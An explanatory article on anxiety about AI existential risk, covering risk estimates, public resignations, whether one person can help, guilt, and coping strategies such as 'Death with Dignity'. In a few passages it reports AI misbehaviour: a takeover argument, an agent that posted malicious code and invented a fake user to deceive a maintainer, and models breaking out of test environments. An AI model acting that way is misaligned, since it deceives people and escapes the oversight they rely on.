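# Distress about existential risk from AI and whether one person can help

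## The fear and the three uncertainties behind it

Some people believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or take control of the world from humans, and this belief distresses them. AI researchers have warned of such outcomes for more than a decade, and since 2023 the warnings have also reached people outside the field. Much of the distress comes from not knowing whether the danger is real, whether anyone can reduce it, and whether the worried person has anything to contribute.

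In 2023 a content writer with a degree in English literature posted *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. She first worried that ChatGPT would take her job. While trying to find out all she could, she came across an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had just left Google, and her worry went from "what if AI takes my job" to "what if AI kills me". She spent a month looking for an expert consensus that predicted a milder outcome, and found none. The estimates she collected varied so much that she compared them to diagnoses from about 30 different doctors.

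She also felt paralysed. She had a GCSE in maths (the exam pupils in England take at about 16) and some basic HTML, which she had taught herself at 15 to customise a blog. She was fairly sure these would not solve the problem, and she lacked the social standing or media skills to warn other people. Her friends and family thought the whole thing was ridiculous. She found it very hard to motivate herself to save money, look after her mental health or find a job she liked.

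She was asking three questions at once, and it helps to pull them apart.

- **Is the danger real?** The answer depends on how the technology develops and on what companies and governments do about it.
- **Can anyone reduce it?** A person may think catastrophe likely and still think it preventable, or may think it likely and past preventing.
- **Can I reduce it?** Here the answer turns on one person's skills, money, health and circumstances, and on whether somebody else would do the same work anyway.

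Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. An engineer may doubt that the danger exists but be confident of being useful if it does. The content writer could have become certain of the danger and still not known what she could do about it. Only a very low estimate of the risk would have settled all three questions at once, which may be why she spent every free second searching for one.

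### The terms and the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want it to. AI safety is the wider field of research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

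People in the field use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Two people with different figures may therefore have different events in mind.

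The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives, with nothing gained otherwise, has an expected value of five lives. A very small chance of preventing a very large disaster can therefore have a higher expected value than a certain but modest good. A person who judges actions by expected value cannot dismiss trying to help merely because the chance of success is small.

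Some researchers expect catastrophe partly because of how modern AI is built. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well in training, rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in a new situation. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw from this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to behave as if it wanted things, much as a chess program behaves as if it wanted to win. Its goals may be far from what the engineers intended, just as humans, whom evolution selected for survival and reproduction, came to crave ice cream. In their view, a superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people,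 who would be unable to stop it because it could think far faster than they do, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that no human had anticipated.

Current AI systems already show a mild form of the problem. Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, worries that models learn to score well rather than to help. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his example, a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In the test, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project, then created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was acceptable.

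The argument has gaps, and Kraus lists three things nobody knows: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overpowering humanity, and what people will do before such a system exists. Catastrophe could also happen without a rogue system, if people use powerful AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure.

### How large people think the risk is

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the risk ranging from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Surveys of groups give a narrower range, but the most quoted ones are now old.

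The oldest estimates still in wide use come from a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It brought together domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert put it at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and that few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade one another. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

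Such estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages did. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute gave a personal opinion that this probably affected the tournament's own participants less.

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very large figures. These results came out in 2024. AI Impacts ran another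 round that year, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed those results as coming soon.

People who seek out others who take the danger seriously will also tend to hear very high estimates of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' figure, though the question differed slightly and the audience had chosen to attend.

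Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median estimate as 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. This threshold is well short of extinction, so the figures aren't comparable with the 0.38% and 3% from 2022. The domain experts of 2022 gave 12% for a catastrophe defined the same way. The new forecasts therefore give no clear sign that experts have grown more pessimistic, although the two groups are different people and 42% of the earlier group had been to an effective altruism meetup.

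Some people close to the work now give much starker warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that, in Hubinger's personal view, the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In November Christiano, by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and being in control, with no human able to stop them, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover need not mean extinction. Christiano put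 the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. For the coming year alone, Christiano's estimate was nearer 10% than 1%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

Nobody measured these probabilities. Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 AI models and got an answer of about 10%, but this does not help much, because the models had learned from what humans write. The content writer could not have settled the question by collecting estimates until they agreed. In 2022, well-informed people spent months arguing with one another and still disagreed about as much as when they began.

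### How the fear reached the public

For years the argument was made mostly in books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and on specialist forums. Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 brought it to newspaper readers. That year hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts.

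Resignations followed, and for a time attention to each one faded. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024. He counted about 1 million in two days for the post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of slowing development.

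On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In seven posts on X, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the count at 169 million by 13 September. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any shares in the company would have vested. Giving up that equity made it harder to call the warning a sales pitch.

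The replies from inside the company alarmed people more than the resignation had. Hubinger called Coxon "correct" in the post that gave the estimate of more than 10%. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate", and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Sceptics answered quickly. Albergotti (2026), for example, wrote in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that talk of extinction draws attention away from economic and social harms.

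The size of Coxon's audience is poor evidence about the danger. Lichtenberg points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible as people repeat it, whether or not it is true. More senior people had said much the same as Coxon and reached far fewer readers. By September 2026 the public was already angry about data centres and electricity bills, which made people more willing to listen.

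Coxon's post gave its readers nothing to do. In a *Fortune* commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon named no project to stop and no law to pass, and addressed the main call to action to fellow researchers in the labs. Forlini thought the post was more likely to create anxiety than change. A friend of Forlini's, an arts reporter, was in roughly the same position as the content writer three years earlier. The friend had asked in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Forlini had no answer to pass on from Coxon.

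Fear of extinction is different from worry about jobs, though one can lead to the other, as it did for her. Job loss from AI affects only some people, and a person can prepare for it by saving or retraining. Extinction would kill everyone, and the prospect of it makes saving and retraining look pointless. A survey that measures only whether people feel anxious about AI will group the two fears together.

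The forum's replies to the content writer already contained the main positions that people take today. Some readers encouraged her to get involved. One found it empowering to work on the problems that caused the worry, and a former teacher who had moved into AI safety work said the field needed many kinds of skill and offered to take bets on finding a position that could use hers. Others told her to accept how little she could control and to live well regardless. One of them quoted C. S. Lewis, who advised people afraid of the atomic bomb to live as they would have lived in the plague years of the sixteenth century. A commenter with a master's degree in machine learning doubted that the fear was justified and said the pessimists spend too much time together and reinforce each other's extreme views.

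## The case for acting on a small chance of helping

The readers who encouraged the content writer to get involved held a view that several organisations argue for at length. The fullest version comes from 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good. Its name is the length of a typical career, 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international treaty to halt development of the most powerful AI, makes a similar case to possible volunteers. Neither sets the argument out in exactly these steps, but each step appears in what they publish:

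1. An existential catastrophe would be so bad that even a small chance of one matters a great deal.
2. Some kinds of work make the catastrophe less likely.
3. Few people do that work, so one more person can add something.
4. Many worried people have never tested whether they could do it.
5. Testing costs little compared with a working life.

Therefore someone who does not know whether they could help has a reason to find out, and the doubt is no reason to stop.

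### How well the steps hold up

The claim about the stakes rests on expected value. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, a guide to the risk that humans lose control of AI, holds that even a 1% chance of extinction is worth taking very seriously. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* argues that a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths should count for as much as the certain death of 80 million people. By the same calculation, the median superforecaster's 0.38% comes to about 30 million deaths, so a person can agree with the superforecasters, the more sceptical group in the 2022 tournament, and still accept the claim about the stakes.

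Some effective altruists put the stakes far higher because they also count people who have not been born yet. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explained the reasoning in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. If the future will be much better than the present, bringing it forward by a year gains one extra good year, while preventing extinction saves the whole future. Preventing 8 billion deaths is reason enough to act, even without counting future people.

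It is less certain that any work lowers the risk. 80,000 Hours points to research on inspecting, monitoring and containing AI systems, and to laws and international agreements. It also admits that most respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought alignment harder than other problems in AI, and that some people think progress is virtually impossible unless all AI development stops. PauseAI is close to that view. Its *Take action* tells people just starting out in alignment research to consider switching to advocacy unless they are extremely skilled, because without a pause they won't have time to become useful. 80,000 Hours still encourages people to go into research, although Todd also wants a pause of a year or two at the critical moment and thinks someone has to build political support for it. A newcomer who accepts the whole argument will get conflicting advice. Todd also concedes that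 people who join a leading AI company to make its systems safer may speed up the development they are worried about.

The field is small but growing fast. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A 2025 analysis counted 1,100, and 80,000 Hours now thinks there are a few thousand. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000. Todd thinks that 1,000 or 2,000 people work full time on loss of control, while somewhere between 100,000 and a million work on making AI more capable. These figures are rough. Todd told a reader that he bases his own estimate on knowing the organisations in the field.

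The small number of people in the field matters because early entrants can take the most useful projects, leaving less useful ones for those who come later. Todd's example is METR, a group that measures how close AI is to automating AI research. It has told interviewers that it has far more worthwhile projects than staff to run them. But the field may have grown tenfold in four years, which makes this part of the argument weaker than it was. Todd also says that many of the jobs attract a lot of applicants for each place, so the small number of people doing the work doesn't mean that few want to do it.

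The content writer, for example, had ruled herself out without testing whether she could help. Todd told 80,000 Hours that people tend to equate the problem with technical research and so overlook the need for managers, communicators and policy staff. He described Jess Whittlestone, a philosophy student who at first could not see how to have much impact. She tried evidence-based policy, moved into AI policy, and came to lead the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. One success story is weak evidence of how often this happens, but Whittlestone could not have learned whether she could have much impact by thinking about her degree.

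Volunteers have tested on a smaller scale whether one person can help. An Australian maths teacher, commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an appeal on behalf of PauseAI, described writing to politicians and sometimes meeting them, despite having no connections, technical skills or capital. The teacher reasoned that 50 better-connected people should have been doing this but weren't. Another Australian volunteer, who works in IT, took about six hours to write a first email to a politician and left the first meeting confused and demoralised. That volunteer still feels unsuited to the work but thinks it is an effective way to contribute.

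### What a test involves

Todd describes a route that takes about three months. The person first learns about the main problems, timelines and organisations, perhaps by taking an introductory course. They then pick a broad kind of work and talk to as many people in it as they can. He suggests asking each of them what to do over the next three months to be best placed to get a particular job. After that, the person applies widely for jobs and for fellowships that train newcomers, uses any spare time to produce a piece of real work to show employers, and finally reviews their progress.

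PauseAI asks for much less. Its list of first steps includes emailing a politician, handing out flyers and going to a protest, any of which a person can try within a week.

A test can be worthwhile even when success is unlikely. Suppose someone thinks they have a one-in-ten chance of being good at the work, and would do it for ten years if they were. A three-month test would yield, on average, a year of useful work. These figures are invented, and with a one-in-a-thousand chance the average would fall to about four days. Three months without pay is also a lot for someone with rent to cover, although the reading and the conversations can be done in the evenings.

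Short timelines make the test more urgent, but it is still worth doing. Todd thinks almost everyone should plan at least five or ten years ahead, because there will probably still be useful things to do after the next three. He calculates that even if someone had only five years left to work, a year of training that made them 20% more productive would roughly make up for the year spent on it.

A worried person may also doubt that the danger is real, or that anyone can reduce it. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, deals with both doubts by reasoning that she can help only if the problem is real and solvable. She therefore acts as if it is, and lets herself feel sad about the cases where nothing would have worked. This is a reasonable way to choose between kinds of work, but a person who gives up a career to work on a danger that was never real has still lost that career.

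### The claim that acting brings relief

People who make this case often add that acting will make the worried person feel better. A longtime PauseAI volunteer tells every new recruit that "action is the antidote to anxiety". Todd says he feels "a bit less stressed" when he is doing his part. In 2026, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on existential risk and similar causes, and some wrote that their anxiety had fallen after they started this work.

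Whether an action eases a person's distress is a separate question from whether it reduces the risk from AI. Signing a petition might calm a person and leave the risk unchanged. A demanding research job might reduce the risk slightly and ruin the researcher's health. PauseAI's page on psychology describes the stress its writer felt while working on it, partly from fear of the end of the world and partly from pressure to do something about it, and says that such stress can motivate people or paralyse them.

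Greenberg explains the relief by comparing it to a treatment for depression in which people go back to activities they used to enjoy, whether or not they expect to enjoy them. If he is right, seeing friends or walking the dog might help as much as lobbying. Feeling better after a protest is therefore poor evidence that the protest worked, and a person who protests mainly for the relief has little reason to check whether it did.

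### A duty with no limit

The most serious objection to the argument for acting is that it has no obvious stopping point. If an hour of work is worth doing because billions of lives are at stake, so is the next hour, and an evening off will always look like the wrong choice. Moral philosophers call this problem demandingness, where a principle seems to require more of people than anyone can reasonably give. In an interview with Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez reported that one respondent to his survey wrote that the need is effectively unlimited and so "'I did enough today' almost never arrives". More than half of the respondents reported guilt.

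Strictly, the five steps support only a test with an end point, but this test is hard to fail. Todd suggests that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere and then look again. He suggests that people who can't change jobs donate, correct misconceptions online or help build political support. This advice is sensible, but it includes no point at which a person has done their share and can stop.

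Encouragement can add to the guilt. PauseAI tells its readers, "Your actions matter more than you think." Rodriguez noticed that her own guilt came partly from believing she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. She admitted she was confused about what to do, because feeling humbler would be good for her but would seem to work against the message of 80,000 Hours, a charity that urges people to be ambitious.

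Greenberg argues mainly that guilt and constant alarm make people less useful. He says fear prepares the body for a short burst of drastic action, and people who stay in that state for months damage their health and their work. He compares this to training for the Olympics, where even an athlete who cares only about winning does not train at the limit every day, because that leads to injury or burnout. Some respondents similarly described swinging between frantic effort and exhaustion in their own work.

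Greenberg also borrows a distinction from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. People who drive themselves with harsh self-criticism are running on "dirty fuel". It often works, so they are afraid to give it up, but it does serious psychological harm and may not last. "Clean fuel" is any motive that doesn't cause that harm, such as curiosity, the company of colleagues or pleasure in getting better at something. Greenberg does not expect anyone to switch overnight and suggests trying other motives on small tasks first.

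Rodriguez resisted some of this. She thought great fear was the accurate response to a great danger, and she suspected it kept her working. Greenberg then asked her a question devised by the psychologist David Burns, which was where she would set a dial that controlled how much fear she felt. She said she would turn it down a long way, though not to zero. Other advice leaves more room for fear. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection of resources last updated in 2023, suggests that some people may need to face their terror and turn it into motivation, and warns that what works for one person may be bad for another.

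The athlete analogy is persuasive when applied to people who are already overworking, but it does not set a limit on the duty. It justifies only as much rest as improves the work, so someone who could work 70 hours a week for years without burning out would still have no excuse for working 50.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took a different approach in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays from the 2010s. He wanted people to work on a problem because they care about it rather than out of obligation. In one exercise, he has them stop using the word "should" and ask what would happen if the task went undone. If they still want to do it, they don't need the guilt, and if they don't, they can let the task go. He also rejected the idea that people earn rest by finishing their work, since there is always more of it, and recommended a pace they can keep up. He thought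 that a person's mood need not be as grim as the state of the world, which addresses Rodriguez's worry.

Greenberg goes further and denies that the unlimited duty exists. In his view, "you should" means nothing unless it refers to some goal or standard, though he acknowledges that many philosophers disagree. Without that duty, people still have the things they value for their own sake. For most people these include preventing the deaths of strangers, as well as friends, family and pleasure. He thinks neglected values become harder to ignore over time, and that this is one cause of burnout.

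This does set a limit, because time with friends no longer has to be justified by making anyone more productive. But the argument for acting then no longer applies to anyone who cares little about strangers or the future. It still gives people like the content writer a reason to test themselves, since they plainly do care. Rodriguez told Greenberg that part of her had wanted to work 80-hour weeks because that seemed the most moral thing to do. She said she had to grieve for that part of herself, and she decided to have a child anyway.

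## The case for accepting limits and living well

Rodriguez still thought her work might make a difference. Other writers expect catastrophe, doubt they can prevent it, and have had to work out how to live with that. They argue that a person's peace of mind should not depend on whether humanity survives, though most of them still work on the problem.

### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post usually called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was plainly not going to solve alignment, and suggested that people try to help it die with slightly more dignity. The date led some readers to hope he was joking. Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) that he had heard Yudkowsky say basically all of it on other days.

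Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post was partly about motivation. If the chance of survival is close to zero, doubling it leaves it close to zero, and few people can motivate themselves to work for that. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three possible responses. People can change their psychology (which is hard), persuade themselves that success is likely, or change their goal. Yudkowsky changed the goal to raising the log odds of survival.

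The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. A 50% chance gives odds of 1, and a 0.01% chance gives odds of about 1 in 10,000. Yudkowsky measures dignity by the logarithm of these odds. If the logarithm is base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity, whatever the starting odds. The last column below multiplies the gain in probability by 8 billion people.

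| Chance of survival before | After one bit | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 800,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | about 80 million |
| 10% | 18% | 8 | about 650 million |
| 50% | 67% | 17 | about 1.3 billion |

Thirteen doublings of the odds, or thirteen bits, would take the chance of survival from 0.01% to about 45%. The first five would take it only to 0.3%, so the people who did the early work would see almost no change, even though the later gains depended on it. Someone who looks only at the percentages may therefore feel that the first row isn't worth the trouble. Yudkowsky expected far fewer than thirteen bits. He thought a few projects would add a few bits, more bad news would follow, and then everyone would die.

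The new score helps people who understand the figure of 800,000 lives but can't make themselves care about it. People who are moved by expected value don't need the score, because that figure already gives them a reason to act.

The score can also mislead someone who is unsure how bad things are. Suppose a person thinks there is a 90% probability that the chance of survival is 0.01% and a 10% probability that it is 50%. One project would double the odds of survival in the first case only, and another would add one percentage point in the second case only. On average, the first project scores 0.9 bits and the second about 0.006, yet the second raises the overall chance of survival by about eleven times as much. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this, saying he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, because effort matters most there, and had burned himself out to some degree.

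His advice was less passive than the slogan suggests. He told readers to keep regretting the likely outcome and keep trying, though they could also rest, as he was doing. He also told them not to lie about the situation, panic in public, or break ethical rules for a plan that would probably fail anyway.

He especially criticized people who assume that whatever their plan requires is true, on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise. People who do this once tend to do it again. A plan that needs three such assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. Rodriguez makes an assumption of this kind when she acts as if the problem is real and solvable, though it is a mild one because it doesn't tie her to any particular solution.

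### Playing to your outs

Ladish agreed with the strategy but disliked the name, which made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. A good player who is far behind works out which draws would save them and plans for one to come, even if it probably won't, rather than trying to lose by less. Ladish wanted people in AI safety to look for ways humanity could still survive and be ready to use one. He also wanted to keep hope, which he found motivating even when the chances were low.

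Several commenters thought the comparison was dangerous because a Magic player knows what is in the deck, while nobody has a list of the ways to survive AI. Someone who believes that buying time is the only out might do something reckless to get it and ruin a better option they hadn't noticed. Ladish had already warned against staking everything on one clever scheme and had called violent plans dumb and unlikely to work. He answered that having too few people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. One critic replied that a few people could do great damage. Ladish admitted that he knew of no outs at the time, so his phrase improved a newcomer's mood but gave them little direction.

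Ladish had some evidence for the complaint that Yudkowsky was spreading despair. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had hurt their motivation. Ladish was fairly sure this effect was real but didn't know how large it was. Nobody counted how readers of the original post reacted, but one said it had brought them to tears, and another said it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment.

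Yudkowsky had expected the complaint. He wrote that he had tried for a while not to panic people, and that it hadn't particularly worked. His institute, MIRI, kept working, and in 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote their book for the general public.

### Being all right without winning

Duncan Sabien wrote *A Way To Be Okay* (2023) when he thought he might well die before his child turned 12. He draws on his advice to middle school pupils not to put their "victory conditions" inside another person's head. A pupil who will feel settled only when a parent admits to being unfair may wait for ever. Many pupils don't realise they can choose a different condition.

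Sabien argues that a person who needs humanity to survive AI in order to feel all right depends on something they barely control. He suggests that they aim to do the best they can with what they have, and judge themselves by that. Extinction would still be a terrible loss, but it would not mean they had failed.

Sabien adds that people often blame themselves for not giving more when they had nothing more to give, so the better choice they regret not making never existed. He also says that time before an ending still counts. Girls in Afghanistan went to school for nearly two decades during the American occupation, and the Taliban's return did not undo those years. Sabien takes no position on whether the occupation was worth it.

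In a later postscript, Sabien admitted to a commenter that he had been wrong on one point, and that people should be "Potential Knights of Infinite Resignation". Kierkegaard's knight gives up all hope of getting the thing he most wants but does not stop wanting it. Sabien thought he had missed this because, when one of his goals turns out to be impossible, he looks for another way to serve the same deeper value. Readers who can't swap goals so easily may have to grieve first.

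His standard is hard to apply, because nobody can check whether they did their best. He says "best" means a realistic best, but a person prone to guilt will suspect they could have managed a little more. *Uncertainty about my impact used to cause tons of anxiety* describes another way to find relief. Its writer realized they would keep trying even with basically no hope, and so stopped comparing their life with an easier one. This worked for the writer, but it removes the option of stopping, which an exhausted person may need.

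Journalists and readers sometimes asked Yudkowsky how he coped. In December 2025 he gave a full answer because Raymond Arnold, a fellow forum member, asked him to, though he doubted it would help anyone. Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, describes three methods:

- **Refusing the role.** As a writer of fiction, he finds the character who goes mad as the world ends a cliché, and he declines to become that character.
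- **Looking outward.** He thinks the end of the world is about the world, and that dwelling on his own feelings would make it about him.
- **Deciding to stay sane.** He avoids telling himself that he will break down, because he thinks people do some foolish things only because they expect to. He compares this to getting up in the morning by picturing himself getting out of bed and then letting it happen.

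He expected almost nobody could copy these methods and told readers to find their own. He wanted them to see staying sane as a skill, which gives some hope that they can learn it. He made an exception for people whose trouble comes from brain chemistry, for whom medication may be easier and more effective.

All three methods address how a frightened person behaves, and they may do little for the fear itself. Yudkowsky says that some suffering may be as direct as the pain of a burn, and that he has no simple way to switch it off. In the comments on *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, one reader had no plans to go insane but was still anxious about everyone dying. Another asked what people should do if their sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on a world that won't last. Yudkowsky offered a minimum plan, "Stay still, die quietly", to use until they thought of a better one. This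 would not have helped the content writer much, because she was already paralysed. Acceptance-based therapy gives more practical instruction, as people practise letting a fear be present while they do what they value.

### Living as if there may be a future

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) thinks AGI would very likely destroy everything of value if people built it soon. He still tells his readers to live a mostly normal life, because a normal future might happen and people who haven't prepared for one will worry about that too. Someone who has spent their savings because they believed the world was ending will also find it harder to admit they were wrong. He expects a life of pure fun to feel empty within a year or so, though he would do the most important things on a bucket list early. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* describes someone who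 instead chose long mornings in bed with coffee, familiar television and the same pub every other weekend.

The practical decision these beliefs most often affect is how much to save for a pension. Mowshowitz recalls that RAND Corporation staff who planned for nuclear war saved nothing for old age because they doubted they would live to see it. In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, Tobes (2024) describes meeting an alignment researcher at a London party in 2022 who said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension. Tobes then spent weeks wondering whether to cut his own contributions.

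Suppose someone's savings would be worth £100,000 at retirement, but there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe kills them first. The expected value of the savings is then £80,000, which is a reason to save somewhat less but far from a reason to stop. If the chance of catastrophe were 80%, the expected value would be £20,000, and spending the money now would look much more attractive.

How much less to save depends on how badly a person would mind being poor in old age. Economists often assume that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice as much to spend. On that assumption, leaving out interest and any state pension, a person who puts the risk at 20% should plan to spend 80% as much each year in retirement as while working, and a person who puts it at 80% should plan to spend a fifth as much. A pound would then be worth five times as much to the second person in retirement,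 which makes up for having only a one-in-five chance of using it. Even that person should have something to live on in retirement, though a state pension might already provide enough. The researcher's colleagues, who still took the minimum, may have been acting sensibly given what they believed.

A chance of great abundance could raise or lower the expected value of savings. Fortune reported Elon Musk's view that AI will produce so much wealth that saving for retirement is pointless. Suppose the chances are 20% for catastrophe, 30% for abundance and 50% for an ordinary future. If abundance makes savings worthless, their expected value drops to £50,000. But the new wealth might go mainly to people who already own shares while wages collapse. If that made the savings worth four times as much, their expected value would be £170,000. According to *How much money should we be saving for retirement*,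 some people with short timelines save more than usual because they think the stock market has not priced in AGI. Mowshowitz also thinks starting with capital would be very important in some transformed worlds.

Retirement money is also easier to withdraw early than many worried people assume, at least in the United States. Jeff Kaufman points out in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) that savers have several ways to do so. Mowshowitz put the cost of emptying an account at 10% plus the tax due. A commenter on *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* argued that a Roth account, in which savings grow free of tax, beats an ordinary taxable one even for someone certain that the world will end by 2030. But one person commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *No one in my org puts money in their pension* regretted every contribution they had made, mainly because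 of Google's release of Gemini 1.5.

Mowshowitz advises against large debts other than a mortgage. A loan due in 2033 lets a person spend more overall only if they don't intend to repay it, and they may still have to.

The calculation about pensions does not apply to having children, because a child's life has value from the start and not only at the end. Mowshowitz says that people should still have children, and that he would rather exist for a while than never exist. He would make exceptions for the very few people unusually well placed to reduce the risk. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* quotes a letter to an infant daughter in which her mother hopes to give her "a good childhood" but does not promise a long future. The case for having children is weaker for anyone who fears that AI could cause suffering worse than death, or who could not bear to raise a child while expecting to lose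 them. Mowshowitz would not hide the danger from his own children, but he sees no use in telling them that they may not grow up.

Education lies between the two, since it takes years now and its benefits come later. If a four-year degree would normally be useful for 40 years of work, and there is an 80% chance of catastrophe ten years from now, someone starting the degree today can expect about 13 years of use from it. That is a third of the usual figure but still three times as long as the degree took. Shorter courses, and subjects a person enjoys studying, lose less of their value. It is harder to say what to study. In 2023 Mowshowitz recommended learning to code, and added that if AI wiped out the demand for programmers, people would have bigger worries. AI now writes a great deal of software and people still need to earn a living, so this advice has aged badly. His suggestion to stay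 healthy, flexible and financially secure has held up better.

### Whether acceptance becomes an excuse

People could take all this advice as permission to do nothing. Someone who could have helped may decide that the problem is out of their hands, believe this is wise, and feel better. The danger grows if enough capable people do this.

Yudkowsky's reply is that giving up earns no bits under his score. Sabien's standard also requires a person to try, and he says he will look for chances to help, not just wait for them. Mowshowitz thinks people who stay sane and solvent will be more useful if they later get a chance to make a difference. He also questions how much the world loses when a worried person stays out of AI, since he thinks most people who enter the field hoping to help end up making AI more capable.

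These replies work for people who already know roughly what they can do, but they are weaker for people who don't. Sabien concedes that many people need the opposite lesson, because they blame circumstances for things they could change. The content writer had never tested her skills, so she could not know whether helping was beyond her. For someone in her position, a time-limited test of her skills should come before acceptance.

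An outsider often can't tell acceptance from retreat. In 2021 Tobes met a machine learning PhD student who was horrified by the thought that AI would kill him, and lonely because nobody in his lab took the danger seriously. A year later the student had left the PhD and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him.

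## The case that the fear outruns the evidence

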